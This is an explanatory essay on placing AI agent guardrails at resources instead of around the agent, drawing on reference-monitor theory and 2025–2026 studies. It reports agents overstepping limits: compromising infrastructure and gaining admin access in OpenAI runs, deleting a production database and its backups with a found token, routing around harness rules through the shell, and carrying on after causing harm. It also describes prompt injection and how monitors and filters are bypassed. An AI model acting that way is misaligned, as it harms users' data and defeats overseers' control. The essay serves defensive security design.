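# Placing AI agent guardrails at the resource rather than around the agent

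## What a reference monitor is and where an agent's actions can be checked

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools over many steps. A program called the harness runs the model, carries out the operations it requests and returns the results. Agents edit code, query company databases and change cloud settings, typically with the authority of the person who started them. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide which actions to allow and which component will allow or block each one.

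An agent-side guardrail is a check in the prompt, the model or the harness that acts before a request leaves the agent. Resource-side enforcement is a check by the resource itself, or by a component that every request to the resource must pass through, whoever sends it. The resource is whatever the agent finally reads or changes, such as a table, a stored file, a cloud service, a host or a device. The usual reason for wanting resource-side enforcement is prompt injection, in which the model reads a web page or document containing text phrased as an instruction and follows it. A guardrail close to the model has to cope with that manipulation, whereas a database rule against deleting invoices applies to a manipulated agent just as it does to a careless employee.

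### One action from request to resource

Suppose a manager asks an agent to delete last month's test accounts from a customer database. The harness combines this request with the developer's standing instructions, a list of tools and whatever the agent has read so far, and passes the text to the model. A check is already possible at this stage, through a filter on the incoming text, a rule in the instructions, or the model's training to decline certain requests.

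The model answers with a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and its arguments. The harness can compare the call with a list of permitted ones or ask the manager to approve it. If the call passes, it goes to the tool. Many tools sit behind the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents reach external services. In the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host application runs several clients, and every request is self-contained. The server may be a local process or a remote service, according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification. The server can check the arguments too, but the protocol cannot guarantee that it does. The Model Context Protocol specification of November 2025 states that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level and that implementors must build the access controls.

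The principal, which is the identity under which a system authorises a request, often changes at this stage, and the change is easy to miss. The server may hold the database password, in which case the request reaches the database under the server's identity. If the server logs in with one shared account, the database cannot distinguish the manager's agent from anyone else's.

The request leaves through the operating system of the machine where the agent runs, or through the boundary of a virtual machine around the agent, and a monitor can check it there. On the network, a gateway, which is a separate service, can allow or refuse each request. The database server then authenticates the principal and applies its own permissions. Finally, the server reads or writes files on a disk, where file permissions and encryption keys allow one more check.

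An agent with a shell can write a script that opens its own connection to the database, and a check on tool calls then covers only the command that starts the script. *Tether* (2026), a monitor for agents that work in a terminal, addresses this problem by inferring what a command does from its system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system) and its network traffic. Earlier monitors assume structured calls with known meanings and explicit targets, but shell commands do not come in that form.

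### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard for judging such checks since the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes the threat as a malicious user, someone with legitimate access who runs programs on the machine to subvert its controls. Barriers around the system don't stop such a person. A prompt-injected agent fits this description fairly well, since it also starts inside the system with valid credentials.

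Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every reference by a subject (a user or program) to an object (a file, a device, another program) against a list of what that subject may do. The list can be drawn as a matrix with a row for each subject, a column for each object, and the permitted operations, such as reading or writing, in the cells. Anderson used "reference monitor" for the concept and "reference validation mechanism" for its implementation in hardware and software. Much recent work on agents calls both a reference monitor.

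The mechanism has to meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, and it must always be invoked. Anderson noted that if the check has to be suspended for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and verifiable. The mechanism must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

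Anderson applied the requirements to a real machine, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user program to its own area of memory. But programs relied on GCOS III for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. GCOS III did not qualify as the monitor itself, because it and its supporting software ran to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and penetration teams had already broken its security.

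Anderson thought trustworthy builders could make a secure query system on comparable hardware if the monitor checked every reference to the data and users had only the query facilities, with no means of general programming. These conditions apply almost unchanged to agents. An agent with one narrow query tool may meet them, but not if it also has a shell, which allows general programming.

### Four principles from 1975

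*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms, four of which bear directly on where to put a check.

Complete mediation means checking every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder applied this to initialisation, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and required a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. They were also wary of saving time by remembering the results of earlier checks, since authority can change in between. This concern applies to the monitor described in *AgentBouncer* (2026), which intercepts an agent's system calls and asks a language model to judge those outside a prepared profile. The monitor keeps each decision for the rest of the run, and can extend an approval from one resource to everything below a common ancestor.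 This avoids many repeated judgements, but an approval given before the agent reads a hostile document remains in force afterwards.

Least privilege gives each program and user only the authority that the job needs, which limits the damage from an error. Fail-safe defaults start from no access and list the conditions that permit it. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because a faulty rule that grants access tends to block legitimate work, and somebody complains, whereas a faulty rule that denies access tends to let improper requests through, which nobody notices in normal use. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small so that it can be inspected closely, since ordinary users do not try improper paths and only close inspection will reveal them.

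Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege had become a staple, while simplicity and complete mediation, the two principles a reference monitor depends on most, had "failed to thrive".

### What one has to trust

The trusted computing base is the set of all components whose failure would break the security policy. The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) defined it as all the protection mechanisms in a system, including hardware and firmware, and added that confidence in the base falls as its code grows. Its correctness also depends on what administrators enter, such as a user's clearance, so even a flawless monitor will enforce the wrong permissions if its permission table is wrong.

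*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, places the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the monitor in the trusted base. The model stays outside, and the security argument does not depend on how it behaves. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built along these lines, with the agent in a small virtual machine and the monitor on the host. The monitor can refer an action to a second language model, but only when the written policy leaves that action open. The second model is also kept outside the trusted base, because it reads untrusted content and an attacker could inject it too. The system therefore guarantees only that every effect passes the monitor before release. Whether the monitor releases the right ones depends on the policy and the second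 model.

The tamper-proof requirement rules out any check, however well written, that the program it restrains can change. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated this with a hardware register that holds the range of memory a program may use. The register protects nothing if the program can load a new value into it, so a second mechanism has to guard the register, and a third has to guard the bit that marks the privileged program. The same problem can arise when a harness keeps its list of permitted commands in a settings file and runs under the same user account as the commands it executes for the model. An agent that can write to that file can change the list, and an agent that can run arbitrary commands under that account can probably stop or replace the checking process as well. An agent might do this without any attacker involved, simply while trying to clear an error message.

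Rules in a prompt have the same problem to a greater degree, because the rules and the attacker's text share one context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack that used an untrusted document or website to plant instructions in the memory feature of the ChatGPT app for macOS, which is meant to store the user's own preferences. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. The paper classes this as a failure of tamper resistance, among other things.

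### The checking points against the three requirements

| Where the check sits | Always invoked? | Tamper-proof? | Verifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and model | No; the model applies a rule with some probability | No; injected text enters the same context | No; only statistical evidence is available |
| Harness | For declared tool calls, but not for what a script does once it runs | Only if the agent cannot write to the harness's files or control its process | In part; each update reopens the question |
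| Tool or MCP server | For calls through that server | If it runs under an account or on a machine beyond the agent's reach | Easier when the server offers few operations |
| Operating system or virtual-machine boundary | For all effects of this agent, if no unmonitored channel leads out | Yes, short of an escape from the isolation | The monitor can be small, but the host needs trust too |
| Gateway | Only if no other path to the resource exists | If the agent cannot administer it | Good for fixed rules, poor if a model decides |
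| Service, such as a database server | For all callers, except accounts that skip the rules | Unless the agent holds administrator rights | The server is large; its policy may be short |
| Storage | For this copy only | While keys and host stay out of reach | Simple rules that express little |

Each row passes only under a condition, and the gateway's is the easiest for designers to take for granted. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes ARM, a gateway that runs as a separate process and is the sole MCP proxy between the model's client and the tool server. The paper credits ARM with all three properties, but complete mediation depends on a deployment with no alternative path. If the agent also has a shell, or the database accepts connections from the whole office network, ARM loses that property even though its code hasn't changed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows a monitor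 to span several proxies and gateways, provided that together they mediate every security-relevant action and nothing can bypass them.

A 2026 incident at OpenAI shows how an indirect path can defeat a restriction on direct ones. According to the same paper, agents in internal training and evaluation runs, with some model-level safeguards off, worked in separate sandboxes under network restrictions but could all use a shared package registry. The registry could make outbound requests on their behalf, and its writable storage let supposedly isolated runs communicate. With no outside attacker directing them, the agents compromised infrastructure at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. Under least common mechanism, another of the 1975 principles, every shared component is a potential information path between its users. Finding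 such components requires a deliberate inventory of routes.

Checks at the resource can also be bypassed. Many services have an owner or administrator account that skips the ordinary rules to allow repairs. If the agent's tool logs in with that account, perhaps because it made the first demonstration work, the service does not apply those rules to the agent. Anderson's consequence then applies, and the agent becomes part of the security apparatus. It would have to be tamper-proof and verifiable itself, which no language model currently is. An agent may also reach the same customer records through a copy, such as a nightly backup or an export for the analytics team. The original table's permissions do not protect a copy unless someone sets them up again.

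Formal proof helps only with verifiability. *Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor whose core has proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Operators must still trust the compiler and runtime, and they must protect the monitor and the path that dispatches calls from modification. The monitor also cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its policy.

### How close is "at the resource"?

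An agent's action can be checked in the harness, at the gateway, in the service or in storage, each closer to the resource than the last. Checking closer to storage generally leaves fewer ways to bypass the check, but it also leaves less context for judging the action. A check in the harness can use the manager's request to delete test accounts. A check at the gateway has only a query and a caller to go on, one in the database has a role and some rows, and one on the disk has only blocks of data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this a semantic gap and illustrates it with a web browser. The operating system can limit which directories the browser writes to, but only the browser has the information needed to decide which cookies go to which site.

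A reasonable working rule is to enforce each restriction at the position nearest the resource where its terms still mean something, which is not always the lowest position. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) discusses agents that operate a browser through clicks and keystrokes. A policy about keystrokes would make little sense, so ceLLMate, a sandbox the paper describes, enforces its rules on the HTTP messages that the clicks produce. Whether a position is at the resource or around the agent also depends on the resource. The operating system guards a file on the agent's own machine, but for a remote database it is part of the agent's surroundings, and other callers reach the database without passing through it.

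### The old principles in a 2025 design

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentSandbox, a framework built on four security principles. Least privilege, complete mediation and psychological acceptability (controls that people will put up with) come from the 1975 list, while defence in depth (several layers of protection) emerged later. In AgentSandbox, a persistent agent keeps the user's profile and never communicates with the outside. For each task, the system creates a temporary agent, gives it only the data the task seems to need, and discards it afterwards. Filters examine the messages passing in and out.

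The evaluation of AgentSandbox used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks with planted injections. Averaged over the four task suites, the attack succeeded in about 44% of cases without a defence and in 4.3% with AgentSandbox. Success on tasks without an attack fell only slightly, from 83.8% to 82.0%. (The paper's text gives 58.84% as the undefended attack rate, but that is the average of its column for usefulness under attack.) The comparison used a single style of injection, so it is weak evidence of how well AgentSandbox would work against an attacker who adapts to the filters.

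The result is good evidence for giving agents less data. But AgentSandbox falls short of the 1975 definition of complete mediation because it checks the agent's messages rather than every access to the data. Zhang and colleagues assume that the defender controls the agent's whole design, and they place all the filters around the agent, so a script with its own database password would bypass them.

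## What guardrails around the agent see and how they fail

Like AgentSandbox's filters, any guardrail around an agent is limited by the input it receives. A rule in the prompt works only if the model follows it. A classifier receives text, a command filter receives a shell command, and the person asked to approve the command usually sees only that same command. The sandboxes that harnesses start restrict effects directly, but users often leave them off.

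*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked 40 coding-agent harnesses for ten kinds of security mechanism. Of the 400 combinations, it confirmed the mechanism in 205, found it absent in 83 and was inconclusive for the other 112. About half of the confirmed mechanisms are off by default.

### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest guardrail to add is a written rule. It can go in the developer's standing instructions or in a rules file, which sits in the top-level directory of a code repository and which the harness loads into the model's context. The model usually follows the rule, but nothing forces it to.

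*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a 278-word rules file with a gate, a filter containing no model that blocked forbidden requests to a mock web service. Three coding agents ran with their permission prompts off and faced four temptations: an old route marked as not to be used, a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction and a recommendation to install an invented package. In 90 steps behind the gate, the agents made five attempts at forbidden requests, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked every such request. With no gate and a neutral text in place of the rules, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs.

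These numbers can't be used to measure how much the rules reduce crossings, because an error in the run script left the gate on whenever the rules file was in use at the three web boundaries. There is weak evidence, from very few runs, that the rules help. In all five runs without the file, one agent used an access token it had found in the repository. With the file, the token never reached the service, and the gate blocked the agent's one other attempt.

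The file also made one agent perform worse. Two of the file's rules conflicted on these tasks, which Dhuri had not planned, and contradictory prose rules produce no error message. OpenAI's Codex CLI followed the rule that the hidden tests did not expect, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other agents' scores barely changed.

### Three checkpoints for a classifier

A classifier is a model that labels text, for example as an attack or as personal data. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails runs classifiers on the prompt before each model call and on the response afterwards. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* notes that nothing checks the parameters the model passes to a tool, and that content from a tool can influence the agent before any check on the model's input.

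AWS fills the gap with hooks, functions that the harness calls at fixed moments. The first hook checks each incoming message before the model runs and replaces any that break the policy. The second checks the parameters of each tool call and can cancel the call. The third checks what the tool returned and can replace it with a notice that the content was blocked.

Only the check on parameters can prevent a change to a resource. The check on the incoming message runs before the model has chosen a tool. The check on the result runs after the tool has run, so withholding the confirmation from the model doesn't restore a deleted row. Even the parameter check doesn't receive the state of the customer table or anything from a program that the tool has started. AWS presents the checkpoints as an addition to other controls and assumes that the agent's tools already have only the privileges they need.

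Classifiers also make mistakes on inputs unlike their training data. *Parallax* (2026) describes a layered checker for agent actions that blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions at its strictest setting. A classifier trained on injection text caused 14 of those blocks by labelling ordinary file writes, deletions, emails and web requests as attacks, with full confidence. The default setting sends such actions to a second evaluator instead, and blocked none of the 50.

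### Tool policies, command filters and sandboxes

A coding harness usually gives the model built-in tools for reading, writing and searching files, and a shell for everything else. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) compares how six major harnesses guard the built-in tools and the shell. Because the built-in tools are part of the harness, it can check the path in every call and allow the call, deny it or ask the user. Codex, OpenCode and Cursor allow all writes inside the project folder by default, while Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot ask first.

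Those policies don't apply to the shell, which runs other people's programs. Harnesses therefore match the text of each command against patterns that allow it, deny it or send it to the user. Default patterns range from none in Cursor to about 150 in Claude Code. Copilot has 122, and its filter takes up 5,600 lines of code. Anderson wanted a mechanism small enough to test completely, which probably rules out thousands of lines written to anticipate shell syntax.

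A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files and network addresses a command can reach, however the command is written. This makes it closer to resource-side enforcement than the other guardrails are. Its weakness is that the harness or the user decides when it applies. Of the six harnesses, only Codex and Cursor turn it on by default, and both offer to rerun a failed command outside it. Three others leave it to the user to turn on, and OpenCode has no sandbox. A sandbox also can't protect the files the agent is working on, because they have to be inside it.

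### What went wrong in 290 public reports

Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026 and across 13 harnesses. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. They sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits that demonstrated an attack path, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

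The researchers first labelled 100 reports by hand to define the categories. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed its output and refined the definitions. A report could have several causes. The model contributed to 168 reports, the harness to 218 and the user to 105.

On the model's side, the most common failure was an action that didn't match what the user wanted (130 reports). In 56 reports the model failed to follow an explicit instruction, and in 28 of those the harness had dropped the instruction when condensing a long session. Prompt injection accounted for only 21 reports, so a defence that looks for hostile text would have found nothing in most of these reports.

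The harness's share includes 147 failures of guardrails, which fall into three overlapping groups:

- In 77 reports, shell access fell outside the tool policy. The harness refused a read or a write through its own tool, and the agent did the same thing through the shell.
- In 52, a filter was blind to effects, because it judged the text of a command and the harm lay in what the command did.
- In 41, the sandbox fitted the work badly. It blocked test suites or builds, which pushed users to turn it off, or it left exposed the files and credentials inside it.

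Another cause, found in 130 reports, was a fixed policy that was too loose for one task or too strict for another. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The harm was often serious. Among the incidents and exploits, 42% reached beyond the project folder. Of the cases where the report made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent loss. In 68% of the cases where the report recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened.

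These reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate. People report a wiped drive, but hardly anyone reports that a filter worked, so the collection omits sessions in which nothing went wrong and harms that guardrails prevented. The 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about Copilot don't show which is safer, because nobody knows how much each was used. The harness's large share may also be partly due to the source, since people use GitHub issues to complain about software. The study does establish that these failures happen across many products, usually without an attacker, and it gives a usable list of the ways they happen.

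### Why the text of a command cannot settle its effect

A command filter's list of forbidden shell commands is never complete, because many different commands can produce the same effect. A worse problem is that the same command can have different effects depending on where it runs.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to clear out old build products and compile again. The agent proposes the same standard command in two project folders. In one folder, the project's build file deletes only the build products, and in the other it deletes the source code and its history. A filter that reads only the command receives identical input for both folders and must give the same result, so it is wrong in one of them, however many patterns it checks. The filter could also read the build file, but that file may call a script, and the script may start a compiled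 program with no readable source.

Wu and colleagues measured the problem with 102 tasks in which a routine command runs a tool with hidden destructive behaviour. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They had one language model decide whether to approve commands and varied the information it received.

| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
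|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | none |
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

More text made the approver stricter but no better at telling the dangerous task from its harmless twin. Using the files involved to predict the effects prevented at least as much harm as observing them, but the approver still blocked most of the harmless twins. For the last row, the system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there with the network off, and records its system calls. The approver gets a short report, and Caper then keeps the result or rolls it back.

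Rollback works only for effects that stay inside the container. It can't retract a request to a remote database, so Caper cuts the network first. The tests didn't include an attacker who adapts, for instance by using a tool that does nothing harmful until the observed run is over.

### Approval fatigue

Asking a person to approve actions doesn't reliably overcome the limits of filters, because the prompt usually shows the command and not its effects. In 31 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, which is the usual result of approval fatigue, the habit of accepting prompts unread once there are too many of them.

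Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, which suggests that they read plans but approve commands without reading them. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

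Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, changing the text of one permission prompt in each session to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the company's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for that check, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so someone overseeing a production database might refuse more often. Those caveats less easily explain the decline within a session, from about 17% of dangerous commands caught early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

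Approval prompts can still block many attacks when something refuses the requests. In Zhu and colleagues' trials across six harnesses, switching on automatic approval raised the success rate of planted attacks from 29.2% to 95.6%. It also raised the share of legitimate work completed, which is why people switch it on. The trials were automated, presumably with no tired person to accept a request, so attacks probably succeed more than 29.2% of the time when real users handle the prompts.

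### How well automated checks perform

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, and it has unusually detailed published results. The harness allows read-only tools and edits inside the project folder. Everything else goes to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose from the classifier's input so that it can't persuade the classifier, and removes tool results because injected text would arrive in them. The classifier's fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about the calls it flags. A separate probe scans tool results and adds a warning when one appears to contain an injection.

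The classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated an earlier remark as consent.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17%. On 128 requests that made the goal clear but left the target or the acceptable risk open, auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to their deliberately ambiguous requests and don't regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's. Part of the gap comes from coverage, since 36.8% of the 253 state-changing actions were edits inside the project,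 which never reach the classifier. When the expected command-line program was missing, agents edited the underlying state files instead. This is the reverse of the shell loophole, because the agent-side guardrail checks commands but not edits made through the file tools. Among the actions that did reach the classifier, it still missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

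Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. The measurement included attacks that Anthropic never had access to. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. That result is mainly due to the models, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without the classifier. The same test is more informative about OpenAI's equivalent, a reviewer built into Codex, which cut successful injections from 19.03% to 5.83% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

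Adding examples to the written policy can also improve results. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested models that judge tool calls against 28 rules, using 2,643 synthetic calls. All 23 models available for the comparison caught a larger share of violations when the rules included examples and counterexamples. One of them, Jev 1.14, went from catching 89.3% of violations to 98.2%, while its needless interruptions fell from 30.6% to 4.8% of 252 harmless actions. Beno works for a company that sells an approval product, but the dataset and rules are public.

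Simple filters also did fairly well in the same trials by Zhu and colleagues. With lists of allowed commands, attacks fell and agents completed slightly less legitimate work. With lists of forbidden commands, attacks also fell, and agents completed slightly more. Cutting off the network was far more effective, reducing attack success from 57.1% to 0.8%, but completed work fell by 24.5 percentage points. These results all come from one model, GLM-5.2, on 23 coding tasks. In some of those tasks, a permitted command still gave the agent another way to perform the forbidden operation.

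The good and bad results are consistent if a check's success depends on whether the danger is visible to it. The commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous as written. In Wu and colleagues' hidden-tool tasks, the commands looked routine, and 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm under auto mode, though the classifier was an OpenAI model. On a broader benchmark, harm still occurred in 14.8% to 18.8% of tasks under five systems that judge text, compared with 19.7% with no approval step and 6.7% with Caper.

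### Proposed actions and executed actions

Better classifiers may close much of this gap, but they would not answer a structural objection. Fatmi (2026) argues in *Faramesh* that guardrails and filters constrain what a model proposes, but nothing ties the execution of an action to a decision that authorised it. An action that reaches the tool by another path therefore still runs.

This argument holds only where one component checks an action and another executes it, which is the normal case for shell commands, remote services and databases. But when a harness refuses a call to its own file-writing tool, that call writes nothing, because the harness also does the writing. For cases where checking and execution are separate, Fatmi proposes moving the decisive check from the agent's surroundings into the executing component, which would accept an action only with a signed approval for that exact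 action. Fatmi's company builds such a layer. In a test on one machine, all 10,000 direct calls without an approval failed.

NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* also argues against relying on the harness. It separates behavioural controls, which influence what an agent tries, from infrastructure controls, which limit what it can do, and counts prompts, model safeguards and harness logic as behavioural. Some newer harnesses let developers replace core functions with plugins, and in NVIDIA's view a layer built to be modified cannot reliably protect its own controls from modification. Safety logic in the harness also encodes assumptions about model behaviour that go out of date as models improve. Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, found that Claude had often worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

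NVIDIA develops a runtime meant to hold the controls instead, and its argument doesn't distinguish between changes made by developers and changes made by the agent. A developer's freedom to swap plugins is a problem for whoever has to vouch for the deployment, but it doesn't by itself let the agent change anything. The objection is strongest when the agent can install plugins itself or, as in the earlier settings-file example, rewrite the harness's rules. Running the harness under a separate account largely removes that power, but the harness's tool policies would still cover only its own tools.

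## Listing every route to a resource and choosing where to enforce

Running the harness under a separate account stops the agent from rewriting its rules, but the agent may still have other ways into the database or the storage behind its tools. Finding them takes an inventory, and the work goes in this order:

1. List the resources that the agent's task touches, including any copies of them.
2. For each resource, list every client and interface that can reach it, whether or not anyone meant the agent to use it.
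3. Find the credential that each route uses, and every place that holds a copy of it.
4. Choose the last point that all the routes pass before the effect, and put the check there.
5. Remove any route that avoids this point, or make the resource refuse it.

Choosing the enforcement point is the fourth step because nobody can judge a check without the list of routes. A gateway in front of a database looks complete if the list includes only the agent's own tool, but much less complete once the list also includes the dashboard that the buyers use.

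### Fifteen routes to four resources

In an invented example, a food wholesaler has 12 branches and uses an agent to reorder stock for branch 7. The agent reads stock levels and places orders in a database that all the branches share. It saves reports to a bucket (cloud file storage), runs on a Linux host, and can change the branch's cold room temperature through a controller.

| Resource | Agent's own tool | Direct interface | Other client | Leftover credential | Service with more authority | Routes |
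|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders database | Ordering tool | Connection opened by a script | Buyers' dashboard | Password of an old migration account | Replenishment service for all 12 branches | 5 |
| Reports bucket | Report tool | Cloud storage API | – | Access key in a retired export script | Publishing service | 4 |
| Linux host | Command tool | – | – | Remote-login key from the installation | Job scheduler with administrator rights | 3 |
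| Cold-room controller | Temperature tool | Controller's network port | Maintenance contractor's app | – | – | 3 |

A filter on the agent's tools checks one route to each of the four resources, which is 4 of the 15 routes. One check at each resource, where its routes meet, can cover all 15. These checks are rules in the database server, an access policy on the bucket, permissions in the host's operating system and limits in the controller's firmware.

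Covering a route means only that its requests reach the check. If the old migration account is exempt from the database's rules, somebody still has to delete the account or remove its exemption. The buyers' dashboard is a legitimate route and stays open, but it is on the list because an agent that can operate a browser might find a buyer's session still logged in.

The four checks also miss a backup copy of the orders database and the disk that stores the live database. A program can read the disk directly without sending a request to the database server. The inventory should list the backup and the disk as separate resources, each with its own routes. The designer has to stop listing at some depth, and should then write down what the deployment relies on without checking.

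### Leftover credentials, direct interfaces and copies

Leftover credentials are probably the hardest routes to list, since nobody planned them as routes. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes an audit of a fleet of healthcare agents. The audit found keys in shell start-up files, configuration files that any account on the machine could read, and settings files in the agents' workspaces.

An agent can use such keys without breaking into anything. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines agent skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts. Many frameworks run them directly on the user's machine. The scripts can then use the machine's environment variables, cloud credential files and network connection without anyone approving the use of a particular key. The security literature calls this ambient authority.

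PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database on 24 April 2026 after an AI coding agent found a leftover key. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the Cursor agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched unrelated files, found a root-level API token, and deleted the database and its volume-level backups. A report in the AI Incident Database (2026) adds that the agent was trying to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, which took one API call. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage.

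The leftover token gave the agent direct access to the provider's interface, and the same call could reach the backups. A filter on the agent's database tools would probably not have detected it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that the provider, Railway, restored the data, apparently in full, and broadened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. Railway enforces the delay at the resource, regardless of how a caller obtained the token. The delay only helps with deletion, though, and a token that can delete a database can usually do other damage.

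### The confused deputy

A route can also run through a service that has more authority than the agent. The wholesaler's replenishment service is allowed to write orders for all 12 branches. If the agent asks it for an order for branch 3, the service writes the order under its own account, so the database's rules allow it. When a caller gets a program with more authority to use that authority on the caller's behalf, the program is called a confused deputy.

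The name comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, about a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so its maintainers had given it permission to write there. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user supplied the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The operating system allowed this because it checked the compiler's permission, not the user's.

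Hardy considered and rejected the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files. It could refuse the whole directory, but some users might have legitimate access to it. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its own authority and its invoker's, but soon found applications that needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file because the user would not have one. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later gave the first formal characterisation of freedom from confused deputy attacks, and proved that access control and capability systems are fundamentally different, in *On access control, capabilities,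 their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines confused-deputy cases using a set R of permitted (subject, resource) pairs. An access is a confused-deputy case when (agent, resource) is in R but (user, resource) is not. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent is allowed to open the HR database, but the employee is not.

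For each route, the inventory needs to record both the person making the request and the account the resource sees. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish five layers at which these identities can differ: the user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the tool's endpoint. They argue that a valid credential doesn't establish that the right principal authorised a particular action.

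Agents can also act as deputies for one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and asks another agent that has it to act on its behalf. Language models are especially susceptible to such requests because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them. In systems that allow sub-agents, the first agent may configure and launch its own deputy.

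The harness can also be the confused deputy. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audits the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to connect models to tools. All three can limit which tools or operations an agent gets, but none of them, by default, checks the values in each call against an authorisation policy. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's default path accepted a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account. ScopeGate, the paper's own check, refused the same call because the account wasn't on the operator's list.

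ScopeGate let none of 48 prepared bypass attempts through. An earlier version had failed the same tests because the special value "not a number" bypassed its limit on amounts. ScopeGate also stopped all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that could see the reason for each refusal. It can run inside the application, beside it or in a central gateway. Mellafe Zuvic considers these placements equally secure as long as every call with side effects passes through the check and the model can't influence the policy.

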